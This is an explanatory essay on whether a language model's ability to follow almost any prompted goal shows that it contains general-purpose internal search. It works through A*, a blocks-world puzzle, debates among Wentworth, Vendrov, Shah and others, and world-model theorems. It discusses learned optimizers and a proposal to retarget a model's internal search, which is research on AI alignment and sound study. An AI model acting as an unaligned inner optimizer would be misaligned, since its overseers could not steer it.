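# Does a language model's ability to follow almost any prompted goal show that it contains general-purpose search?

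## Goals in prompts, and two meanings of search

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to text. A user can get the same model to translate a letter, find the error in a computer program or plan a week of meals by typing a different request. Route-planning software is similarly flexible. It accepts any destination and compares possible routes to it without being rewritten. If a language model will take on almost any goal that a user describes, perhaps it too contains a general planner, which takes a goal as its input and searches for a way to reach it.

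General-purpose search is only one possible explanation for this behaviour. Training might instead give a model a very large number of separate skills, the ability to recall and adapt solutions from its training text, or the ability to write what a capable character would write. To choose among these explanations, we need to be clear about what a model does with a prompt and about the word "search", which researchers use in two senses.

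### From predicting text to following requests

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model by a single task: given some words, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, software picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. (The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

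The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The model learns a lot about language and the world this way, but it makes a poor assistant. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That reply was a sensible guess about what might come next in a document.

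Developers fix the problem with instruction tuning. They collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses and train the model further to predict each response from its instruction. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the exact choice of tasks may not matter much, because the tuned model seems to learn to follow instructions in general. Two more stages usually follow. One trains the model to give replies that people or other models prefer. The other rewards it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. During this stage, models learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

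When a user sends a request, the software joins it to the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the developer, splits the text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. The network's layers process these lists in order and produce probabilities for the next token. One such run is called a forward pass. The number of layers is the same however hard the question is. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 93 in the text-processing part of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026. *Searching for Search*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, concludes that a single pass can take only a fixed maximum number of sequential steps. But a 500-token reply takes 500 passes, and each pass reads the tokens that earlier passes produced. A model could therefore search within one pass or, through its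 written reasoning, across many.

### One model, many goals

A prompt changes only the text the network reads and the temporary numbers it computes from that text. The weights stay the same, so whatever the model gained from the prompt is gone when the conversation ends.

A current language model can handle requests with different criteria for success using the same weights. In three examples adapted from Jurafsky and Martin, one user asks for an English translation of *No tenía lavandería*, a sentence about a missing laundry. Another asks how many slices Albert eats if he finishes two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 each. A third asks the model to run a fantasy role-playing game and invent a character sheet in the JSON data format that includes the words "medalist" and "theta". The translation must keep the meaning of the original, the arithmetic has one right answer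 (48), and the character can be anyone as long as the sheet follows the format and includes the two words.

A *prompted goal* is an aim given to a model through its input text, with the weights unchanged. *Prompt-retargetability* is the ability of one fixed model to pursue many different prompted goals. This ability extends beyond writing. Developers can let a model call a search engine, a calendar or a supplier's ordering system, and this combined system, called an agent, can pursue goals that take many actions in the world. The model still works by choosing the next token, with the available actions added to the tokens it can produce.

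Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, has a formal description that fits this behaviour well. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

a ~ π( · | h, g),

where h is the history of observations and actions so far, g is the task, and π gives a probability to each possible action a. Having g among the inputs is what allows one policy to serve many tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines such a *goal-conditioned policy* as a function of history and goal that becomes an ordinary policy once someone fixes the goal. The goals need not be single end states. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow sequences of sub-goals and either-or goals,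 such as a maintenance robot's task of repairing a machine or else finding an engineer and reporting the fault, and they count instruction following as a case of the same thing.

For a language model, the history is the conversation so far, including anything its tools have returned. The goal is the request, and the action is the next token. The notation does not fit neatly because language models have no separate input for g. The request comes in the same stream of text as everything else, and the network itself has to identify which part of the text sets the goal.

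A goal-conditioned policy is a function from histories and goals to actions, and many different computations can produce the same function. Describing a model as a goal-conditioned policy therefore doesn't settle whether the planner hypothesis is true, because that hypothesis is about how the model computes its actions.

### Search on a road map

A* (pronounced "A-star") is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route, and a small map is enough to show how it works. Six towns have these positions, in kilometres from town A:

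| Town | East | North | Straight line to E | Straight line to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 40 | 72 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 85 | 30 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| F | 0 | 60 | 100 | 0 |

The roads wind, so each is longer than the straight line between its ends. Their lengths are 45 km for A–B, 60 km for A–C, 35 km for B–D, 95 km for B–E, 50 km for C–D, 35 km for C–F and 55 km for D–E.

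A* gives each town it reaches a score, which is the road distance from the start plus the straight-line distance to the destination. The straight-line distance is the *heuristic*, a quick estimate that ignores the roads. At each step, the algorithm picks the town with the lowest score and follows the roads leading out of it. It stops when the destination has the lowest score.

Suppose a driver is going from A to E. From A the algorithm reaches B, with a score of 45 + 40 = 85, and C, with 60 + 85 = 145. B has the lower score, so the algorithm looks at the roads out of B. These lead to D, at 80 + 50 = 130, and to E directly, at 140 + 0 = 140. It now has a complete route, but D's score is lower than 140, so a route through D might be better. The road from D to E brings the total to 135, which replaces the 140. C's score is still 145, so E now has the lowest score and the search ends with A–B–D–E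 as the best route.

Straight-line distance can never exceed road distance, so a score never overstates the length of the best route through a town. The algorithm can therefore leave C unexplored, because no route to E through C can be shorter than 145 km. A version that scored towns by distance travelled alone would find the same route, but only after also looking at the roads out of C and F.

Now the driver wants to go to F instead. B scores 45 + 72 = 117 and C scores 60 + 30 = 90, so the algorithm explores C first. From C, F scores 95 and D scores 160, so the search ends with the route A–C–F.

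Only the destination's coordinates changed between the two runs. The map, scoring rule and code stayed the same. According to *Searching for Search*, A* is retargetable because its distance estimate takes the target's coordinates as an input, so changing them directs the same procedure to a new destination.

A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an August 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, objected that a new goal also needs a new heuristic, because A* heuristics are very specific to the setting and the goal. The post's author, John Wentworth, replied that straight-line distance works for any pair of points in a maze, so the heuristic depends much more on the environment than on the goal. He is right when the goals are destinations, since one formula produces the different numbers in the last two columns of the table. His reply is weaker for other types of goals.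 For example, straight-line distance doesn't help a driver who wants to pay the lowest tolls, even with an accurate map.

### Two definitions

Wentworth defined search a few days later on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as johnswentworth. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) starts with a colleague who, within two years, had settled neighbours' complaints about a party, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and built a prototype of an office. People can evidently take on fairly arbitrary goals and work out what to do. Wentworth calls the planning part of that ability *general-purpose search*, which he defines as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and produces a plan that achieves it, or at least does well by its standard. The range need not include every possible problem.

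Wentworth left the inner workings out on purpose. Many of his readers took "search" to mean generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones, and they reasonably doubted that training would produce anything so wasteful. People rarely plan like that. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries finds a free hour first and then picks whichever shop is near, without listing whole shopping trips. On Wentworth's account, an observer checks that a search process is doing its job by looking at a plan's consequences, but the process itself may work quite differently.

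The other definition is older and concerns only a system's inner workings. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) studied when training would produce a network that is itself an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. They add that this is a property of the algorithm a system runs, and that input-output behaviour is not enough to establish it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. A person did the searching earlier, when looking for a shape that would hold water. Computation that meets this second definition is *internal search*.

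A* satisfies both definitions. Now suppose a surveyor computes all the shortest routes on the map and puts up a signpost in every town. The sign at A, for example, directs drivers for E towards B and drivers for F towards C. A driver who follows the signs takes the same routes that A* would have found. With enough towns, the signposts meet Wentworth's definition as he worded it, since a destination goes in and a good route comes out. They fail the definition of Hubinger and colleagues for the same reason as the bottle cap, since no sign compares two routes or contains a measure of distance.

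Oliver Sourbut commented that Wentworth's definition seems to cover matrix inversion, a fixed calculation that gives the best-fitting line for any set of data. Sourbut preferred to keep "search" for procedures that weigh proposals. Alex Turner suggested the name "general-purpose planning", but Wentworth declined because he wanted readers to think of algorithms like A*. Wentworth's definition does not require a reusable search module that takes an explicit objective, but he thinks trained systems have a relatively high chance of containing one. He argues for this on the grounds that such a module is compact.

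Arguments that infer a planner from prompt-following can confuse two meanings of search. In the input-output sense, a model has general-purpose search if it returns good plans for a broad range of requests, so prompt-retargetability nearly proves it by definition. Safety researchers are interested in the structural claim that the network contains a *goal-independent planner*, a single mechanism that takes a goal as input and performs internal search for many different goals. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* depends on that claim, because it proposes finding the search process inside a trained AI system and setting its target directly to something its developers want. If the system instead relies on many separate learned responses, it has no single target to set, and developers would have to change each response.

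The structural definition is also difficult to apply, because nobody knows quite what a learned search would look like. *Searching for Search* observes that people disagree about whether natural selection counts as search. It also warns that a network might search among constraints or sub-problems and never represent a complete candidate plan, so an investigator looking for a list of candidates would miss the search.

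### The blocks problem

Road maps give a poor idea of how many goals a model may face, so an old puzzle from AI research is a better test case. Labelled blocks stand on a table in one or more stacks. Each move takes the top block of a stack and puts it on another stack or on the table. The stacks' positions on the table don't matter. The task is to turn a given arrangement into another one, and the request fits easily in a prompt, such as "C is on A, and B is on the table. Give the moves that leave A on B and B on C."

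Three first moves are possible here. Putting B on C matches part of the goal, but it buries A under two blocks and leaves at least four more moves. A procedure that followed each option a few moves ahead would find the three-move plan: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B.

Three blocks have 13 arrangements. Six are single towers, another six have a stack of two beside a single block, and in the last all three blocks lie on the table. Any of the 13 can be the start and any of the other 12 the goal, which makes 156 start-goal pairs. For n blocks in k stacks, line the blocks up in any of n! orders, cut the line at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps, and divide by k! because the order of the stacks does not matter. The total number of arrangements is therefore the sum, over k from 1 to n, of

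(n! / k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1),

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the cuts. For ten blocks the sum is 58,941,091, and the number of start-goal pairs is about 3.5 × 10¹⁵.

A model could memorize the solutions to all 156 of the small problems. With ten blocks, a complete table would be too large to store. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Raschka, and there are over a thousand start-goal pairs for each weight. But if a model has learned to treat the blocks' names as interchangeable, up to 3,628,800 pairs collapse into one, and roughly a billion distinct cases remain, few enough for a network of that size to store. A model doesn't need to store cases, though, because a few fixed rules solve the puzzle for any number of blocks without comparing plans.

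## The argument from many goals to one planner

The usual case for a planner begins with storage. People can give a language model more goals than any network could hold separate answers for, so the model must have something more economical inside it. The parts of this argument come from Wentworth's post on general-purpose search and from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, though neither contains it in quite this form:

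1. One fixed model achieves many prompted goals, some of them new to it.
2. A separate stored response for each goal would not fit in its weights.
3. The most compact alternative is one planner that takes the goal as an input.
4. Training favours compact solutions.
5. So the model probably contains such a planner.

Wentworth was making a forecast about trained systems in general, not describing the language models of 2022.

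### Reasons to expect a single planner

Wentworth's argument starts with people. Benito, the man in his example, also had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a website and pick trial hires from hundreds of applicants. He did most of these jobs only once and, by Wentworth's account, decently. He could hardly have learned a separate routine for each in advance.

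A planner that accepts many goals can also run itself on its own subproblems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first run itself with Sacramento as the destination. A planner built only for Seattle would need extra machinery for that leg. Wentworth thinks training favors flexible planners because of this recursion, and *Searching for Search* extends the point to systems with only one final goal, since they also have to handle subgoals.

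Efficient search needs heuristics, though, and heuristics are specialized. If every new goal required a new set, having one planner would save very little. Wentworth has two answers. The first is that there is a general method for making heuristics, called problem relaxation. The planner drops some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution to guide its search on the full one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance as a heuristic.

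The same method works on the blocks problem. A block is settled if it and everything beneath it already match the goal. If we ignore the rule that a block can move only when nothing is on top of it, and assume that every unsettled block can go straight to its final place, the number of moves left is the number of unsettled blocks. In the running example (C on A, B on the table, with A on B on C as the goal), all three blocks are unsettled at the start. A* scores each move by adding the moves already made to the estimate of moves remaining. Moving C to the table scores 1 + 2 = 3, while putting B on C or C on B scores 1 + 3 = 4. A* therefore chooses the right first move immediately, and the next two moves keep the score at 3. The same count works for other goal arrangements.

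Wentworth's second answer, which he also gave about mazes, is that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. The busy shopper's rule of finding a free hour first works equally well for a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. It would be much less useful to someone with plenty of time, because it comes from the shopper's lack of time rather than from any one goal. A planner can also store solutions to subproblems that keep coming up, which speeds up the search for many different goals.

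Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on the post, gave a reason that Wentworth agreed he had missed. Ruthenis argued that agents in the real world often meet situations they could not have memorized a response to. If failure can kill them, they are under direct pressure to be able to work out a new response. Ruthenis saw a similar pressure in machine learning, where developers don't simply repeat the same training examples.

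Hubinger and colleagues had already built a small model of this pressure. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still in play. Training has P bits to spend, and there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a planner that contributes x bits every time it runs costs f(x) of the training budget, and the rest goes on tuning responses to the N situations. Each situation then receives a total of

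(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose 1,000,000 bits are available, and a planner takes 500,000 of them to build and contributes 20 bits per run. With 1,000 situations, tuned responses alone give each situation 1,000 bits, while the planner version gives only 520. With 100,000 situations, tuned responses give 10 bits each and the planner version gives 25. The two are equal at N = f(x)/x situations, where f(x) is the number of bits needed to build the planner and x is the number it contributes per run. Here N is 25,000. Hubinger and colleagues call their assumptions questionable, and the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy matters a great deal for language models.

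### Between a table and a planner

The first premise is true if "new" means that nobody has written down this exact problem. Even a training corpus of ten trillion tokens with a different ten-block problem in every token would cover less than 0.3% of the 3.5 × 10¹⁵ start-goal pairs. But a new pair of arrangements is not a new kind of problem. Benito's jobs were probably familiar in kind too, since someone who has never housed 13 people at short notice may well have booked rooms and phoned friends for favours. The second premise is also true of a plain table of answers, as the block counts show.

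Neither premise excludes a short set of rules. Two are enough for the blocks problem:

- If an unsettled block can go straight to its final place, move it there.
- Otherwise, take an unsettled block from the top of a stack and put it on the table.

In the running example, these rules produce the three-move plan. They never get stuck, and they move no block more than twice. Since any plan must move every unsettled block at least once, their plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. The rules take the goal as an input, handle all 58,941,091 arrangements of ten blocks, and fit in a few lines of code, but they never compare two plans. So the third premise is false for this puzzle if "planner" means something that performs internal search.

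Networks do learn compact procedures of this kind. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discuss an experiment by Caballero and colleagues in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems, out of 100,000,000 possible pairs. A vast number of functions fit those 992 answers but give wrong sums elsewhere, yet the network generalized to problems it had not seen. This is good evidence that training favours regularities over memorized answers, but it is not evidence of search, because addition can be done by a fixed procedure.

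A defender of the third premise can reply that a language model has to deal with far more than blocks and sums. Each area of activity might have its own compact rules, and enough sets of rules would take up more room than one planner. Whether they would depends on what the planner needs to know. Suppose there are K areas and a skill for each takes s weights. A planner takes p weights once, plus m weights per area to represent what actions do there, because it can't compare plans without predicting their results. The planner is the smaller option when

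p + K·m < K·s, which means K > p / (s − m), provided that s is larger than m.

In the blocks problem, a description of the legal moves is about as long as the rules that solve it, so s − m is close to zero and a planner saves nothing. In chess, s − m is large, because the rules fit on a page but strong play without looking ahead takes a large network. A language model needs a lot of knowledge about the world just to predict text. If it would have that knowledge with or without a planner, the comparison is between p and K·s, which favors the planner much more.

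There are no good estimates of these quantities for a real language model. Skills can also share parts. Wentworth expects training to produce a few general pieces rather than many specialized ones, but a general piece could be something simpler than a planner, such as a routine that keeps track of which object is on top of which. The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which rests on a guess about how much different tasks have in common.

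### The cost of running a search

Even where a planner is the shortest solution, it may take a lot of computation to run. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that can solve any maze, which may be shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that measuring simplicity by length ignores running time. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be practical.

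Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. But when training a network, the developer fixes the amount of computation in advance, and training looks for the weights that do best within that limit. Vendrov gives the example of a single pass limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation or memory used to compare candidates is unavailable for improving a direct response. He thought training might well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

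In the blocks problem, ten blocks in five stacks of two allow 25 first moves. With about 25 choices at each of ten steps, there are roughly 9.5 × 10¹³ possible sequences. Vendrov's budget is 5 × 10⁹ operations, so trying every sequence would take about 19,000 times the budget, even at one operation per sequence. Larger networks have larger budgets, but three more steps multiply the number of sequences by more than 15,000.

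Vendrov's claim covers only processes that evaluate multiple candidates, so training might still produce other goal-directed machinery, such as the kind of control a thermostat performs when it compares the temperature with a setting. He also allowed that training could produce search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

Wentworth replied that Vendrov had the wrong kind of search in mind. Trying every option is wasteful, but relaxation and recursion are general methods for reducing that waste, as the count of unsettled blocks does. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov called general methods for producing heuristics "a strong argument" for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, and said he had moved substantially toward that view. But he still thought that the compactness argument was wrong for current machine learning, and that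 recursion would favour a planner only in recurrent networks, which pass information back through the same weights.

Most language models are transformers, and the layers of a standard transformer have separate weights. *Searching for Search* points out that a model must therefore learn a subroutine five times, in different layers, to use it five times in a single pass. A planner that calls itself would use more weights with every call, so recursion would not save space. The objection does not apply across passes, because the model uses the same weights for each new token.

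A little earlier, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had raised the problem of how much computation search takes, in the comments on Wentworth's proposal for resetting a network's search target. He doubted that the systems people care about would contain a search whose goal one could simply swap. He considered the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations, he argued, can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might well consider ten, or even a million, but then most of the computation has gone into producing good plans to choose from.

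If only one plan in 10¹⁰⁰ is good enough, finding it takes about 332 halvings of the set of possible plans. Picking the best of a million candidates accounts for about 20 of those. The other 312 or so have to come from the process that proposes the candidates, which could rely on many learned skills. A network could therefore perform internal search in the strict sense and still owe almost all its competence to those skills.

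Shah then separated two designs Wentworth might mean. In the first, the whole system is one search with one built-in goal. Shah asked why training wouldn't fill such a system with heuristics for that goal alone, much as a chess engine's heuristics are specialized for winning. In the second, the system contains a search routine, and another part of the system gives it problems to solve. Wentworth had something like the second in mind. He said the routine has to accept new goals because it calls itself on subproblems, and that a developer would reset only the goal of the outermost call.

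Shah conceded that this design was plausible and that he had not been thinking about recursion. He still expected a system's abilities to stay closely fitted to the areas its training covered, with search playing only a minor role. Wentworth admitted that most people spend most of their time operating "out of cache", meaning from habit. This somewhat weakens the example of Benito, which shows what a person can do when a job demands planning but not how much ordinary competence depends on it.

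*Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, fits Shah's expectation. According to the letter, one model can serve many purposes, but improving its knowledge is more piecemeal than most people appreciate. This is weak evidence about how the model works, since a single planner would also need new facts for each new area.

### Short descriptions or small weights

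In the fourth premise, Wentworth uses "compact" to mean that a solution requires few weights. The remaining weights can take any value, so more settings of the network implement a compact solution, and training is more likely to find one of them. If each weight had ten possible values, a solution that fixed three fewer weights would have 1,000 times as many settings.

Vendrov had a different explanation for why large networks generalize. Developers commonly train with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and he thought this produced a low L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). A low norm can conflict with a short description. For example, a network whose only nonzero weight is 10 is easy to describe and has a norm of 10, while one with 100 different weights, all close to 0.5, takes far longer to describe but has a norm of only about 5.

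He also argued that if GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, had learned a compact solution, developers should be able to compress it by a factor of 10 to 100. He said they had managed about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network in which half the directions are free, meaning that the weights can change along them without changing the output, already has a lot of freedom in its weights. He added that free directions need not correspond to single weights. For example, if a network's output depends only on the product of two weights, which must equal 6, the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) both work. There is a free direction, but setting either weight to zero breaks the network.

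Bushnaq suspected that the two kinds of simplicity were related. In his analysis, the region of good settings around a solution is broader when the network has fewer and smaller independent features. The number and size of these features look like a measure of complexity, though not exactly program length. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence between the two kinds of simplicity would change his mind, but he gave a counterexample to the stronger claim that simple behaviour always dominates. A network that is just one large square matrix behaves more simply when the matrix has no inverse, but a random matrix almost always has one, so the pull towards simplicity is negligible.

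Three years later, Bushnaq's *Proof idea* (2025) suggested a possible way to join the two sides. It sketches an argument that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks amounts to a form of Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In this version the programs have limited length, running time and memory. In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Bushnaq then derived an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on neural networks. The bound also holds for data unlike the training data.

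If that picture carries over to real training, Wentworth is right that short programs have an advantage, and Vendrov is right that only programs within the computing budget are candidates. A planner would then have to be short and run within that budget. Carrying the picture over is a large step, however, because Bayesian learning takes all settings of the weights into account at once, while gradient descent follows a single path. Developers can also aim for short descriptions directly. Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, works on regularizing a network with description length itself instead of the usual weight decay.

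### How much the conclusion claims

If search is defined by its inputs and outputs, this dispute does not matter, because the conclusion follows almost by definition from the first premise. Oliver Sourbut's line-fitting objection to Wentworth's definition shows how weak the conclusion is under this definition.

To fit a line, put the data in a matrix X and a list of target values y. The weights w that make the squared errors as small as possible are

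w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

provided that the inverse exists. For the points (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 4), the formula gives a line that starts at 5/6 and rises by 3/2 per step. Any other data set gets its own best line in the same way. A problem goes in and an optimal answer comes out, for an unlimited number of problems, but the calculation never proposes a line and rejects it.

Sourbut thinks the deliberation happens before a person applies the formula, when they recognize the kind of problem, recall the formula and judge that it will work. An expert may consider only that one proposal, but Sourbut still counts this as weighing because the expert would have rejected the formula if the data had made it impractical. By this standard, watching a model succeed isn't enough to tell whether it deliberates. An investigator would need to know what the model would have done if its first idea had been bad.

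When another commenter objected that the definition also covered lookup tables, Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out small tables but not the line-fitting formula or the two rules for blocks, so a method can handle many problems and meet the input-output meaning of general-purpose search without meeting the structural one.

Wentworth connects the two through recursion. People solve large new problems by breaking them into subproblems and applying the same general ability to each, which he regards as an explicit search architecture. The blocks rules are a counterexample to the general claim, since they also break a large problem into pieces, one block at a time, without comparing plans at any level. Leon Lang asked him whether solving each piece doesn't require trying out options unless the answer is already in memory. Wentworth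 agreed that trial and error is fine for small subproblems and said that most of the work is in breaking the problem down that far. His account therefore allows for systems that do a great deal of internal search and systems that do almost none.

### Applying the argument to language models

Jacob Cannell, commenting on Wentworth's post, called it "nearly tautological" that sufficiently trained systems would contain general search algorithms. He argued that training is itself a search through the space of possible circuits, that this space includes such algorithms, and that they are useful. But training may never reach a useful circuit, even if the space contains one. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training did not find these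 networks, even though they were close to the ones it does find.

A commenter in another forum discussion applied the idea to language models, arguing that every one since GPT-3 has been a learned optimizer because they all "do search/optimization/learning". The commenter's evidence was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. This is another example of prompt-retargetability, and it supports only the input-output claim. The same discussion included a more careful version, in which a model that follows strange and detailed instructions counts as an optimizer in a weak sense.

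Belrose and Pope reject the inference. They doubt that training produces a network with one part that holds the goal and another that pursues whatever goal it is given. They rely mainly on a passage from Beren Millidge, which argues that a fully flexible system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal and can't specialize in the patterns that one task keeps repeating. This is a good argument about a system that only ever has one goal, but a weaker one about a language model, because its training text and instructions cover an enormous range of goals, and information that is useless for one request is useful for another. Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. Wentworth replied in the comments that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes and still produced very modular ones.

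Ruthenis, who had given Wentworth the argument from novelty, also denies that language models contain the planner. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), he accepts the case that they have no hidden process that searches for actions to serve its goals. He concludes that they lack human-like general intelligence, and he expected this to cap their abilities. Language models have become far more capable since then. Anyone who shared his view that such abilities require hidden planning now has to say either that the planning has appeared or that the abilities never required it.

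His critics had already suggested the second answer. One commenter saw about a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development without being able to do any serious planning within a single forward pass, because it could plan in written text instead. Another thought the chance was much higher.

Wentworth ended up doubtful about applying his argument to current language models, as people now do. In a 2024 comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, he wrote that he was "pretty skeptical" that internal general-purpose search would be the compact solution in current architectures, though with low confidence. He thought that language models could search to some extent by imitating a person thinking out loud. One of the essay's authors asked him to define search rigorously and explain why it would be compact. He answered that nobody yet understood search, or the biases of neural networks, well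 enough to do either.

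## What success across many goals does prove: a model of the environment

An agent's success across many goals can show that it has a *world model*, though it doesn't show how the agent chooses its actions. A world model is information that can be used to predict how actions change the environment. In the blocks problem, it includes the fact that taking C off A leaves A free to move. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent that does well enough on enough goals must contain a world model, even though, as Zhu points out, learning a policy need not involve building one explicitly. Their proof gives a procedure for reconstructing the environment's rules from the agent's choices alone.

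### The conditions and the error bound

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, and it always sees exactly which state it is in. The agent is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

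A robot arm that moves three blocks with a clumsy grip fits this description. The states are the 13 ways the blocks can be arranged. When all the blocks are on the table and the robot tries to put C on A, it succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise C falls back onto the table.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these into a sequence, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth n, including either-or goals. Competence means that its probability of success is at least (1 − d) times the best any policy could achieve. If d is 0.1 and the best possible policy succeeds 60% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

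From such an agent's choices, an observer can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and d = 0.1, the fraction is 0.5 / (50 × 0.9), so the error is at most its square root, about 0.105. Halving that bound takes a depth of 201. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (d = 0.9) gives the same bound of 0.105 if it maintains that rate on goals up to depth 451.

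The bound is weak for rare events. If n and d stay the same and P is 0.01, the error can reach 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard without knowing that a one-in-a-hundred accident can happen.

### Reading a probability off a choice

To find out how often the robot's attempt to put C on A succeeds, the observer gives it an either-or goal. It can make one particular first move and then attempt the stacking ten times with at most k successes. Or it can make a different first move and then attempt the stacking ten times with more than k successes. The first move shows which bet the robot has taken. Between attempts it has to get back to the starting arrangement, which it can always do eventually, so only the number of successes is uncertain. For a true success rate of 70%, the chances are:

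| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The observer raises k one step at a time and notes the first k at which the robot bets on "at most k". A perfect agent switches at 7. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from this k and divide by the number of attempts, which gives 0.65, close to the true 0.7. An imperfect agent may take the worse bet when the two are nearly equal. With d = 0.1 it still has to switch at 7, but with d = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

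Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the starting state and acting there, and one for the outcome. The first move adds one more, so a goal with ten attempts has depth 21 and a goal with 25 attempts has depth 51. The observer can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome, without looking inside the agent.

### Agents that fail at some goals

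The theorem does not cover agents that do well at some goals and fail others completely, as real agents often do. To study such agents, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, then used a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

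Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them, but the procedure still worked. At a goal depth of 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. By that point, the agents' own knowledge of the environment probably limited the accuracy.

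However, these agents were built with a world model. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its bets. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, even from an unreliable agent. It does not test whether a network trained without an explicit model acquires one.

Two later results make the theorem's assumptions more realistic. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version that needs only good average performance over the test goals, so an agent can fail some of them badly. Santiago Cifuentes, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that a narrower range of goals is enough, each with two alternatives, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row. The original proof used goals such as "at most 12 successes in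 25 attempts", which has 16,777,216 alternatives, one for each sequence of successes and failures that would satisfy it.

### Goals that end at the next step

The theorem applies only to agents that pursue goals with several steps. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model, even if it performs perfectly.

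For each state and each set of target states, such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target. If every action in an environment has the same effect, every choice is a best choice, so the agent's list of best actions is compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1. Its choices do show how actions compare. If it grips blocks from the side and not from above, the side grip works at least as often. But it would make the same choice whether the success rates were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

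### A table of answers also contains a model

A policy can contain a world model without doing any planning. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy encodes a model, but they note that their proof does not show whether the agent uses it to plan. The conference version of their paper was titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The later title uses "contain", which is closer to what they proved.

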